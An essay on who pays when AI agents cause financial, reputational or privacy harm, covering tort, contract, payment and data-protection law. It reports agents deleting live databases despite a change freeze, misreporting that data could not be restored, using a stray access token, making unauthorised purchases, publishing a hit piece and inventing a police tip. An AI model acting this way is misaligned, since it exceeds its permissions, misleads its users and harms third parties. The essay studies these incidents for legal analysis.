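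But the records identify only the most immediate victims. The hotels' laundries, cleaners and taxi drivers also lose money, as do their suppliers. The losses could also be more widespread than when a digger cuts a cable, because thousands of businesses may run agents built on the same faulty model. A court could limit claims to account holders of the service that failed, much as New Jersey might. That limit would be arbitrary in borderline cases, as the present rule is.

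Cuéllar argued that if a gas company had to pay every business in an evacuated area, it would have a reason to resist evacuations or to hide information from the officials who order them. Similarly, if a company had to pay for all the trade lost whenever it suspended a service, it might leave a misbehaving agent running. OpenAI was slow to shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face even though it didn't have to pay for lost trade.

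Another reason for the rule is that victims can protect themselves more cheaply than defendants can protect them. A business knows roughly how much it could lose and can insure that amount, but an insurer cannot easily price a defendant's liability to an unknown number of strangers. Lord Denning added that some people install a standby power supply and that most just work harder the next day, which he thought was a healthy attitude.

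This argument is fairly good for hotels, which can list their rooms with two booking services, ask each for compensation if it has an outage, and buy insurance. But Cuéllar acknowledged that many existing business interruption policies might not cover losses like those from the gas leak. The argument is much weaker for individuals. Suppose a marketing firm's agent is tidying up online directories and marks a self-employed electrician as permanently closed. He may lose a month's work before he finds out why customers have stopped calling. He had no chance to bargain with the marketing firm, and he is unlikely to have thought of insuring against its agent's mistakes.

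Economists have a further reason, which is that one firm's loss may be another's gain. The electrician's customers presumably hired other electricians. Suppose that a travel company's agent, looking for cheap rooms, sends a booking service so many requests that it goes down for a weekend. The hotels that depend on it lose $2 million in profit. Most travellers book elsewhere, and rival hotels gain $1.6 million. Society as a whole loses the difference, $0.4 million, plus the cost of repairing the service. (This ignores the travellers' own inconvenience, which should strictly count too.)

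Suppose the travel company could have prevented the outage with a test. If the test costs $300,000, the company should run it, because it prevents a social loss of at least $400,000. But if the company owes the hotels nothing, it has little financial reason to run the test. If it owes them the full $2 million, it will run the test, but it would also pay for one costing $1 million. That is more than the outage costs society, unless the repairs are very expensive. To give the company the right incentive, a court would have to charge it $400,000 plus the cost of repairs.

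The economic argument therefore supports awarding the hotels less than they lost, but not awarding them nothing, as the rule does. The rule's defenders can reply that the rivals' gains would be very hard for courts to measure, and that a simple rule is cheaper to apply. This is reasonable, but it means accepting too little care in some cases to avoid too much in others.

The gap between private and social loss also depends on the facts. If the outage falls on a holiday weekend when rival hotels are nearly full, they might gain only $0.2 million, and society would lose $1.8 million. If the same fault brings down every booking service, there may be no rivals to gain. Some losses have no matching gain, such as the hours Hugging Face's staff spent working out what OpenAI's agents had done.

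### Which exceptions could a victim use?

Most exceptions require a connection between the victim and the defendant that existed before the error. One exception, established in the English case *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), covers careless statements. The House of Lords accepted that a bank that carelessly gives a reference can be liable to someone who relies on it, even without a contract. If a bank's AI agent gives a wrong reference, the recipient has a similar argument. But a disclaimer can defeat that argument, as the bank's did in *Hedley Byrne*.

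California's version of this exception is narrow. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors lost money after relying on a careless audit. The court agreed that their loss was foreseeable, but it limited claims for negligent misrepresentation to people the auditor specifically intended to benefit. The hotels could not use the exception in either country, because they did not rely on anything the travel company told them.

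California also allows claims where there is a "special relationship", meaning that the victim was an intended beneficiary of a transaction that the defendant carried out carelessly. In one case, a notary botched a will, and the woman who should have inherited could sue him. In another, a restaurant could sue a contractor hired by its landlord for finishing renovations to the premises late. A beneficiary could presumably still sue the notary if he had delegated the drafting to an AI agent. But the exception would rarely apply to the company that trained the underlying model, because its staff would usually not know about the transaction or its intended beneficiary.

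A newer line of cases may be more useful for digital harm. In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal data of 62,000 current and former employees of a healthcare company and used it to file fraudulent tax returns. The court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of data on its internet-accessible systems, and that employees could recover purely financial losses. Employees in Pennsylvania could rely on this case if a payroll agent sent their tax details to a criminal. A court could easily distinguish the electrician's situation, however, because the healthcare company had required its employees to hand over their data, while the electrician had given the marketing firm nothing.

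The federal Oil Pollution Act goes further than any of these. After an oil spill, people can claim lost profits that result from damage to property or natural resources, even if they own neither, and they do not have to prove carelessness. If an agent caused a spill by opening the wrong valve at an oil terminal, a fishing crew could claim for its lost catch from the terminal's operator. California has a similar statute for people who earn at least 25% of their income from activities that use natural resources.

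Neither statute would help the hotels, but both show that a legislature can draw lines that judges are reluctant to draw. A statute on agents could cover businesses that earn at least a quarter of their income through the service that an agent disabled. It could also set damages at a fixed fraction of lost profit, to account for what rivals gain.

Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would also cover purely financial loss, but only from conduct that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. Clumsily overloading a website or misreading a directory is probably a mistake rather than a serious wrong, so the duty probably wouldn't cover losses from an agent doing either.

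### The English statement on AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has tried to work out how existing law in England and Wales applies to AI. It published a draft statement in January 2026 and the final version in July. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately, and it does not bind the courts.

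The draft followed the traditional rule on financial loss. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* quotes the draft's position that there is no liability for economic harm "unless there is a 'special relationship' between the parties", where one has voluntarily assumed a responsibility to the other. Such a relationship will usually involve a contract, which a stranger does not have.

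According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce concluded in its final statement that a business presenting a chatbot as speaking with its authority will probably count as the maker of the chatbot's statements, but the developer of the underlying model probably will not. A business is less likely to be responsible if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and unreviewed. The taskforce also thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it could not foresee.

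One sentence in the final statement looks much more generous to victims. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The sentence probably assumes that the defendant owes a duty for that kind of harm. The hotels could argue that an agent overloading a website was foreseeable, but the contractors in *Spartan Steel* could equally have foreseen that a factory without power would lose production.

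A stranger's best argument in England may come from *Tulip Trading v. Bitcoin Association* (2023). The owner of allegedly stolen cryptocurrency sued the developers who maintained the software behind it. The Court of Appeal thought it at least arguable that the developers owed owners a duty, because they controlled the code and updated it to fix faults. The taskforce cites the case and suggests that a developer of an AI application may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to reduce risks.

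Developers update agents frequently, so this reasoning could apply widely. It also seems to penalise a company for fixing its product, but A&O Shearman thinks the risk of being sued for failing to issue an update will outweigh that disincentive. The hotels would still have trouble using the case, because the cryptocurrency owner held assets on the system the developers maintained, while the hotels only depended on a website that somebody else's agent overloaded.

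Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, discussed possible "liability gaps" when the taskforce presented the statement. The Law Gazette reports two: harm where nobody was negligent, and harm whose cause is hard to prove. Even if the hotels proved that the travel company was negligent and that its agent caused the outage, an English court would probably still dismiss their claim.

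## What can a customer recover from the company that supplied the agent?

A customer is in a better position than a stranger because the supplier has to keep the promises in their contract. But the supplier usually writes the contract, and the leading AI companies promise their customers little. A business that suffers a large loss can typically recover no more than a year's fees, unless it persuades a court or arbitrator to set that limit aside. Suing for negligence instead seldom helps, since the usual limits cover negligence too. Consumers have some rights that no contract can remove.

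### What the contracts promise

A warranty disclaimer removes promises about quality that the law would otherwise read into a contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses receive its models "as is", with no promise that the output is accurate or free of errors. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI makes business customers a limited promise that its services will materially match their documentation. If an agent pays without asking, when according to the documentation it always asks first, OpenAI has arguably broken this promise. But OpenAI accepts no liability for services it offers as a beta.

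Both companies also exclude consequential loss, which roughly means loss that depends on the customer's particular circumstances, such as a big sale that falls through because a system is down. Lawyers often disagree about whether lost profit counts as consequential loss, so both companies name it in the exclusion. Anthropic also names lost data.

Both companies then cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI's terms, unlike Anthropic's, lift both the cap and the exclusion in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI's January 2026 agreement keeps the cap and the exclusion.

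An indemnity is a promise to cover what the other party has to pay to an outsider. Both companies indemnify customers against claims that the company's service infringed a copyright or similar right, but not against other kinds of loss that a customer's agent causes an outsider.

Customers also indemnify the supplier. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI related to that application, and the liability cap does not apply. If a start-up's booking agent harms a stranger who then sues OpenAI, the start-up might have to pay the whole claim, but OpenAI would owe the start-up at most a year's fees if the model was at fault.

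Consumers get similar terms. OpenAI limits its liability to what the customer paid in the past year or $100, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. OpenAI also sells personal agents called Dots, which can make purchases. Under its *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for what their Dots do and buy, and must raise errors with their bank or payment provider.

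### A loss of $400,000

Suppose a small wholesaler pays $500 a month for an agent that manages its stock. The agent misreads an instruction and deletes three months of orders. The wholesaler spends $70,000 reconstructing its records, pays its own customers $50,000 for late deliveries, and loses $280,000 in profit.

The exclusion removes the lost profit, which leaves at most $120,000. The cap then reduces this to $6,000, or 1.5% of the total loss. The firm receives that only if it proves that the supplier broke the contract, and its legal fees could easily exceed $6,000.

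An exception for gross negligence would be worth much more to the firm. Suppose it has a 10% chance of proving gross negligence and recovering its full $400,000 loss, and would otherwise receive $6,000. Before legal costs, its expected recovery is 0.1 × $400,000 + 0.9 × $6,000 = $45,400, or about 11% of its loss.

A reasonable argument for caps is that the customer, like the hotels that depend on a booking service, knows best how much it could lose and can keep a backup. A supplier that had to cover every loss in full would have to charge careful customers more to pay for careless ones. This argument is weaker when the supplier could have protected thousands of customers with one test, or when customers had no practical way to protect themselves.

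### When a court can set the limits aside

California law governs Anthropic's contracts with businesses outside Europe. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code stops a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's supreme court held that this rule also prevents a company from capping its liability for wilful injury. Companies can still limit what they pay for an ordinary breach of contract.

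The same court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a release from liability for future gross negligence is generally unenforceable. A disabled girl had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed such a release. The court described gross negligence as a lack of "even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. Anthropic's customers could use this case even though their contract has no exception for gross negligence. (They would normally have to persuade an arbitrator, since both companies require arbitration.)

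An agent's terrible mistake does not by itself show that its supplier was grossly negligent. The wholesaler would have a much better case if, for example, the supplier had received dozens of reports of the agent deleting records and kept selling it unchanged.

European consumers have more protection. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes unfair terms unenforceable against consumers. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other files, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, section 46 requires the trader that supplied the content to repair the damage or pay compensation. A family could use this section if an agent wiped their photographs, though the supplier might argue that an agent running on the supplier's servers is a service, not digital content. In the EU, consumers who lose private data can claim under the new Product Liability Directive.

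Under German law, a company cannot use its standard terms to exclude liability to consumers for gross negligence, and courts apply much the same rule between businesses. But Anthropic chooses Irish law for its European customers, so a German firm might not benefit from this rule.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The closest large precedent is a faulty update, not involving an AI agent, that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion, and that their insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it.

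Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, which would be under 2% of what Delta says it lost. In May 2025 a judge let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta alleges that testing the update on even one computer would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike blames much of the loss on Delta's recovery, which was slower than other airlines'.

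Passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but in June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case because a federal statute, the Airline Deregulation Act, bars state-law claims related to airline services. Even without that statute, the passengers would have had to overcome the rule against strangers' claims for financial loss.

The outage also shows why suppliers want caps. The estimated losses of Fortune 500 companies alone exceeded CrowdStrike's annual revenue of about $3 billion. A faulty update to a popular agent could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and a supplier without a cap might go bankrupt before paying most of them.

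### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive promised him a refund "for the trouble", according to NDTV.

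A worse case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a password problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups stored on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

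The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. He also contacted lawyers.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident, and the article mentions no payment to Crane.

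A lawsuit would have been difficult. Cursor could say that Railway should have asked for confirmation, and Railway could say that Crane left a powerful token in a file. Crane says that Railway never warned him how powerful it was. He also points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destroying live systems, which might support a claim that the product didn't match its description. The rental firms could seek compensation from PocketOS, but if it had to pay, a cap in its contract with Cursor could prevent it from passing on the cost.

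In response to the incidents, Replit separated its customers' test databases from their live ones, and Railway made all deletions reversible for 48 hours, as its employee Abdelwahab explains. So a supplier may fix a problem to protect its reputation even when it would owe very little in damages. But Lemkin and Crane publicised their losses widely on social media, and a customer without an audience would probably have less influence.

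### Purchases the customer did not want

In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to look for cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several US banks who say agents are acting independently of their users' instructions.

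Suppose a shopper connects a debit card to an agent and asks it to buy printer ink for less than $40, but it buys a $900 printer. OpenAI's terms for Dots would direct her to her bank, but US payment law may not help her get the money back from it.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act usually limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised debit to $50 if she reports it promptly. A transfer is unauthorised if another person initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But under the official commentary, a consumer who gives someone access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until she tells the bank to stop accepting their transfers. An AI agent isn't a person under these rules, so the bank could also argue that she initiated the transfer herself, using the agent as a tool. She probably bears the loss under either interpretation.

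Paying by credit card may not solve the problem. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as authorised if whoever made the purchase had even apparent authority. A shop could argue that an agent with valid card details had that authority.

EU law gives her a better argument. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must refund an unauthorised one. The bank's record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove consent. She could argue that she agreed to buy ink, not a printer. The bank could reply that she consented in advance to whatever the agent bought, and it is uncertain which argument would win.

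Better records would settle some disputes. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant saw. These records could show that the agent ignored the $40 limit, but they don't determine who has to pay for the printer.

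Often the simplest solution is to return the goods. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right does not cover some purchases, such as a concert ticket for a fixed date. US law has no general equivalent, so shoppers there would depend on the shop's policy.

She might also argue that the sale was a mistake and so not binding. In the Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a technical fault led two trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades because the person who wrote the profiting program did not know of any mistake when he wrote it. One judge dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an obvious error. That test would be more help to people whose agents make absurd purchases, but a shop would not see an error in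 the sale of a printer at its normal price.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A customer may have a stronger claim if a company's own chatbot misleads them. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88. The airline owed him a duty of care because he was its customer, so he could recover a purely financial loss.

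Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not provide the relevant ones, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns a deployer, not a model developer. But the German ruling on Google's AI summaries and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement both suggest other courts may agree. Since the taskforce gives weight to clear labels, businesses may well add more of them.

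### Singapore's discussion paper

In May 2026, the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority summarised discussions among more than 20 Singaporean lawyers, academics and officials in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*. Most thought existing law could deal with many cases, but a major concern was that every company in the supply chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the user with the whole risk. Some suggested that anyone who supplies an agent knows it can behave unpredictably, and so might be taken to have accepted the risk.

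They considered a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her agent to ask before doing anything drastic. She asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent can't reach a file with her details because the host's servers are down for maintenance, so it hacks them and exposes other people's data. It doesn't consult Alice because she is probably asleep and the class may fill up. Under the supplier's terms, Alice is responsible for everything the agent does. The group proposed judging her conduct by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user" and doubted that such a user should have to watch the agent constantly.

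The group was divided on strict liability. Supporters thought victims would no longer have to work out which company was at fault. Critics objected that it would treat suppliers that invest in testing the same as those that don't, and so discourage testing. This objection seems mistaken, because a supplier that prevents accidents has fewer of them to pay for. Critics also argued, more convincingly, that users might take less care if somebody else always paid.

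One compromise was to apply strict liability only when a business supplies an agent to a consumer, and another was to cap the amount. The first could help Alice but not the wholesaler or PocketOS, which are both businesses.

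## When is an injury to reputation, privacy or peace of mind compensated?

An AI agent can damage people's reputations, expose their private lives or cause them distress without costing them any money. Courts have long compensated such injuries, sometimes generously. But an agent's act often fails to meet one of the conditions for compensation, usually the one about the defendant's state of mind, as with fraud. Victims have the best chance of compensation when the agent identified them to people who believed what it said, and the company then ignored the victims' complaints.

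### Defamation

In the United States, a person who sues for defamation generally has to show that the defendant made a false factual statement about her to someone else that damaged her reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. A claimant who wins can recover lost income and compensation for humiliation and distress.

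An agent's false accusation can meet all of these conditions except fault. The agent's operator often hasn't read it, and the developer of the underlying model has probably never heard of the victim.

The radio host Mark Walters faced this problem when he sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT falsely answered that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). Judge Tracie Cason dismissed the case in May 2025. Her first reason was that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it can be inaccurate (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025), and he admitted that he had not believed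 the answer (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025).

Walters would have lost even if the reader had believed ChatGPT's answer. He was a public figure and could not show actual malice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). He had not shown negligence either, since OpenAI works to reduce such errors and warns users about them. He also acknowledged that the answer had caused him no actual loss.

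In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman reads the opinion as implying that any steps to reduce false output rule out actual malice. If that reading is right, the opinion is too generous to developers. A company can work hard to make its model accurate and still know that a particular statement is false, because the victim has told the company so.

### Google's search summaries

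A German court was much tougher on Google. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop showing AI search summaries that linked two publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps. The summaries had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the web pages cited in the summaries made that link.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because its system had composed a new answer in its own words. Users had little reason to check an answer that seemed complete, and the feature would be much less useful if they had to open every link.

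The court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obviously unlawful statements, nobody would have to remove a falsehood that took some research to expose.

The two cases ended differently partly because the claimants sought different remedies. Walters sought damages, which require fault. The publishers sought an order to stop, which German law grants against whoever caused the interference, regardless of fault (LG München I, 2026). They had also complained to Google, and a similar summary still appeared eight days later, whereas Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction.

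Another difference is that the only known reader of the output about Walters was a sceptical journalist who had seen several warnings, while anyone who searched for the publisher's name and "scam" might have seen Google's summary.

German law also favours the victim on the burden of proof. Google had to prove that its damaging factual claims were true, whereas an American claimant usually has to prove that such claims were false. The court gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, reasoning that an opinion generated by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction.

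The publishers received no damages, although Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. If Google disobeys the order, the court can fine it up to €250,000 each time, but the state keeps the fine. To recover lost sales, the publishers would have to bring a further claim and prove both fault and the loss. The order is also preliminary, and Google is set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

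Other claimants in the United States may do better than Walters. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes how Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for falsely saying that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River will not have to prove actual malice if a court treats it as a private figure. Its potential customers also had less reason to doubt what they read than the journalist in Walters's case did.

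### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then searched through his past work and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

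His first difficulty would be that much of the post was opinion, and a court cannot test whether someone is "selfish". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes a more factual passage, which says he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", but that is fairly close to the truth. He would have a better case if the agent had invented an incident in his past.

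Fault would also be difficult to prove. The agent's operator, who came forward anonymously, says he neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. If so, he could not have known that anything in it was false. Shambaugh could still argue that it was careless to let an agent publish posts about real people without restriction, and carelessness might be enough if a court treated Shambaugh as a private figure.

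Shambaugh would also need a defendant. He could sue the anonymous operator and ask a court to make an internet company identify the operator, but US courts usually want evidence of a good claim first. The developer of the model would be even harder to sue, because the operator switched between models from different companies and Shambaugh might not be able to prove which one wrote the post.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. These were false statements about a named person, but a false statement is defamatory only if it harms the person's reputation. The one quotation he reproduces on his blog makes him sound sensible.

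In Germany he might at least get an order to take the post down. The Munich court prohibited the factual claims about the publishers and also some of the opinions, because those opinions rested on a false connection. He could make the same argument if the agent's accusation of hypocrisy rested on something that never happened.

### Privacy and the leaked images

Most American states recognise four kinds of invasion of privacy:

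- intruding on someone's private affairs
- publicising private facts
- portraying someone in a false light
- using someone's name or likeness without permission

A claimant can recover for distress without any financial loss. But a claim for intrusion normally requires intent, and a claim for disclosure of private facts usually requires that the facts reach the public at large. If an agent emails a patient's medical history to three strangers, that disclosure is probably not public enough.

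OpenAI agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Each user's possible claim depends on what the image showed and who saw it. A medical photograph on an open website could meet the publicity requirement, but a picture of a garden would not be private enough for a claim anywhere. If the leak was an accident, nobody at OpenAI intended to publicise the images or intrude on the users' privacy.

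The users could also sue for negligence, citing cases like *Dittman*, in which Pennsylvania's supreme court required an employer to take reasonable care of its employees' data. But those employees had lost money, and someone whose photograph leaks has usually suffered embarrassment instead. OpenAI's consumer terms would limit the damages from a contract claim. If all 53 users paid $20 a month for a full year, together they could recover at most 53 × $240 = $12,720.

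### Distress and the false police tip

American courts rarely recognise a duty to avoid causing distress by carelessness, so people who sue for distress alone must usually show that it was severe and that it resulted from outrageous conduct that was intentional or reckless. They can recover for distress much more easily as part of another successful claim, such as defamation.

An incident in Philadelphia shows how little these rules cover. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing the model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

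Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not told it not to fill in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

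Probably nobody has a claim. The tip didn't defame anyone because it didn't name anyone. The victim's family may well be upset that a machine invented a witness, but Anthropic did not intend this and the tip was not aimed at them. The police spent little or nothing on it, and even if they had opened an investigation, public bodies usually can't recover the cost of their ordinary services.

Suppose instead that the tip had named a neighbour and detectives had questioned him in front of his colleagues. He would have a real injury, but many states protect people who report crimes from defamation claims unless they knew the report was false or were reckless about it. Anthropic did not know the report existed, but he could argue that it was reckless to let a model use random websites without a rule about forms. A jury might well consider this only careless.

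Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would help the neighbour more than it would help Shambaugh. A person who knowingly gives the police a false account commits a crime, but a person who publishes an unfair opinion about someone usually acts lawfully.

### Discrimination

Discrimination law requires less proof of intent than the other claims, but victims who rely on this often receive less compensation. Suppose an AI recruitment agent learns to reject applicants with career gaps, and so rejects far more women than men. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, a rejected applicant can challenge the practice even if nobody intended to exclude women. The employer can defend it by showing that it is job-related and necessary.

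If she wins, a court can order the employer to hire her and pay the wages she lost. But Congress allowed compensation for emotional harm only where the discrimination was intentional, and capped the total of that compensation and punitive damages at $300,000 for the largest employers. A woman screened out by a process that unintentionally discriminated therefore receives nothing if she would not have got the job anyway. Under German law, by contrast, she can claim compensation for non-financial harm without proving intent or negligence, up to three months' salary if the employer would not have hired her anyway.

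Her right to sue the agent's supplier is less certain, because Title VII mainly covers employers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a man sue a supplier of screening software after employers using it had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The judge reasoned that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the supplier, which could make it their agent in the legal sense. A developer that only sold a general-purpose model to the supplier would be much less directly involved in the hiring decision.

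### Errors that nobody else saw

A claimant in a US federal court also needs standing, which the US Supreme Court made much harder to establish in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared customers' first and last names, but not their dates of birth, with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report listed him as a possible match.

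Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others whom TransUnion had wrongly flagged. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeal court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses had standing to claim damages for the false alerts. It compared the other 6,332 people's reports to a defamatory letter that its writer had left in a drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send those reports later did not entitle them to damages.

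The decision removed 77% of the class, although TransUnion had been equally careless with everyone. Suppose an agent that screens tenants wrongly labels 10,000 people as likely criminals, and landlords look up 2,000 of them before anyone notices. In federal court, the company might have to pay only those 2,000. Its incentive to check the labels would then depend on how many people it expects landlords to look up. That is reasonable if the labels are otherwise harmless, but less so if they stay on file for years.

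The dissenting judges thought that Congress had given each person a right to an accurate file, and that violating this right was enough to let that person sue. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, so some of the 6,332 might have been able to sue there. The federal rule might not stop the 53 ChatGPT users from suing if strangers saw their images, but any user whose image nobody opened would be in a weaker position.

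### What European data protection law pays for

Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage" caused by a breach of the regulation. The company must pay unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under these rules, so the Munich publishers could not.

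The leading EU case, *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), is similar to *TransUnion*. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies, and a man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, though it had told no one else. The EU's Court of Justice held that claimants must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused them damage, but that the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. A European in the same position as the 6,332 class members in *TransUnion* could therefore claim compensation if she proved that the false label had distressed her.

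The Court of Justice held in 2024 that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage. In that case, an electronics shop had given a customer's paperwork to the wrong person, who returned it within half an hour without reading it. Awards can also be small. The same year, Germany's BGH held that a Facebook user could claim for the mere loss of control over data that strangers had copied and published, but suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. At that rate, the 53 ChatGPT users would receive about €5,300 in total.

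### Fixed sums

A legislature can avoid the problem of valuing distress by fixing the amount in a statute. The sums vary enormously, and so do the conditions. The following American laws might apply to a leaked image:

| Law | Sum per person | When it could apply to a leaked image |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | $100 to $750 per incident, adjusted for inflation | The image contains certain data, such as a named person's medical information, and poor security caused the leak |
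| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | $1,000 for a careless breach, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one | A company had made a scan of the person's face from it; an ordinary photograph does not count |
| Federal law on intimate images | $150,000 | The image is intimate, and whoever disclosed it knew or recklessly ignored that the person did not consent |

A victim whose intimate material was leaked would receive far more under the federal law than under the others, but an agent's accidental leak might not meet that law's state-of-mind requirement. The Californian law is much better suited to agents because liability depends on whether the company's security was reasonable.

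Fixed sums also don't guarantee standing. The statute in *TransUnion* set damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, but the 6,332 still could not recover them in federal court. Fixed sums work best in state courts. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue a theme park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint without proper consent, although she did not allege that anyone had misused it.

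### Should courts recognise more privacy harms?

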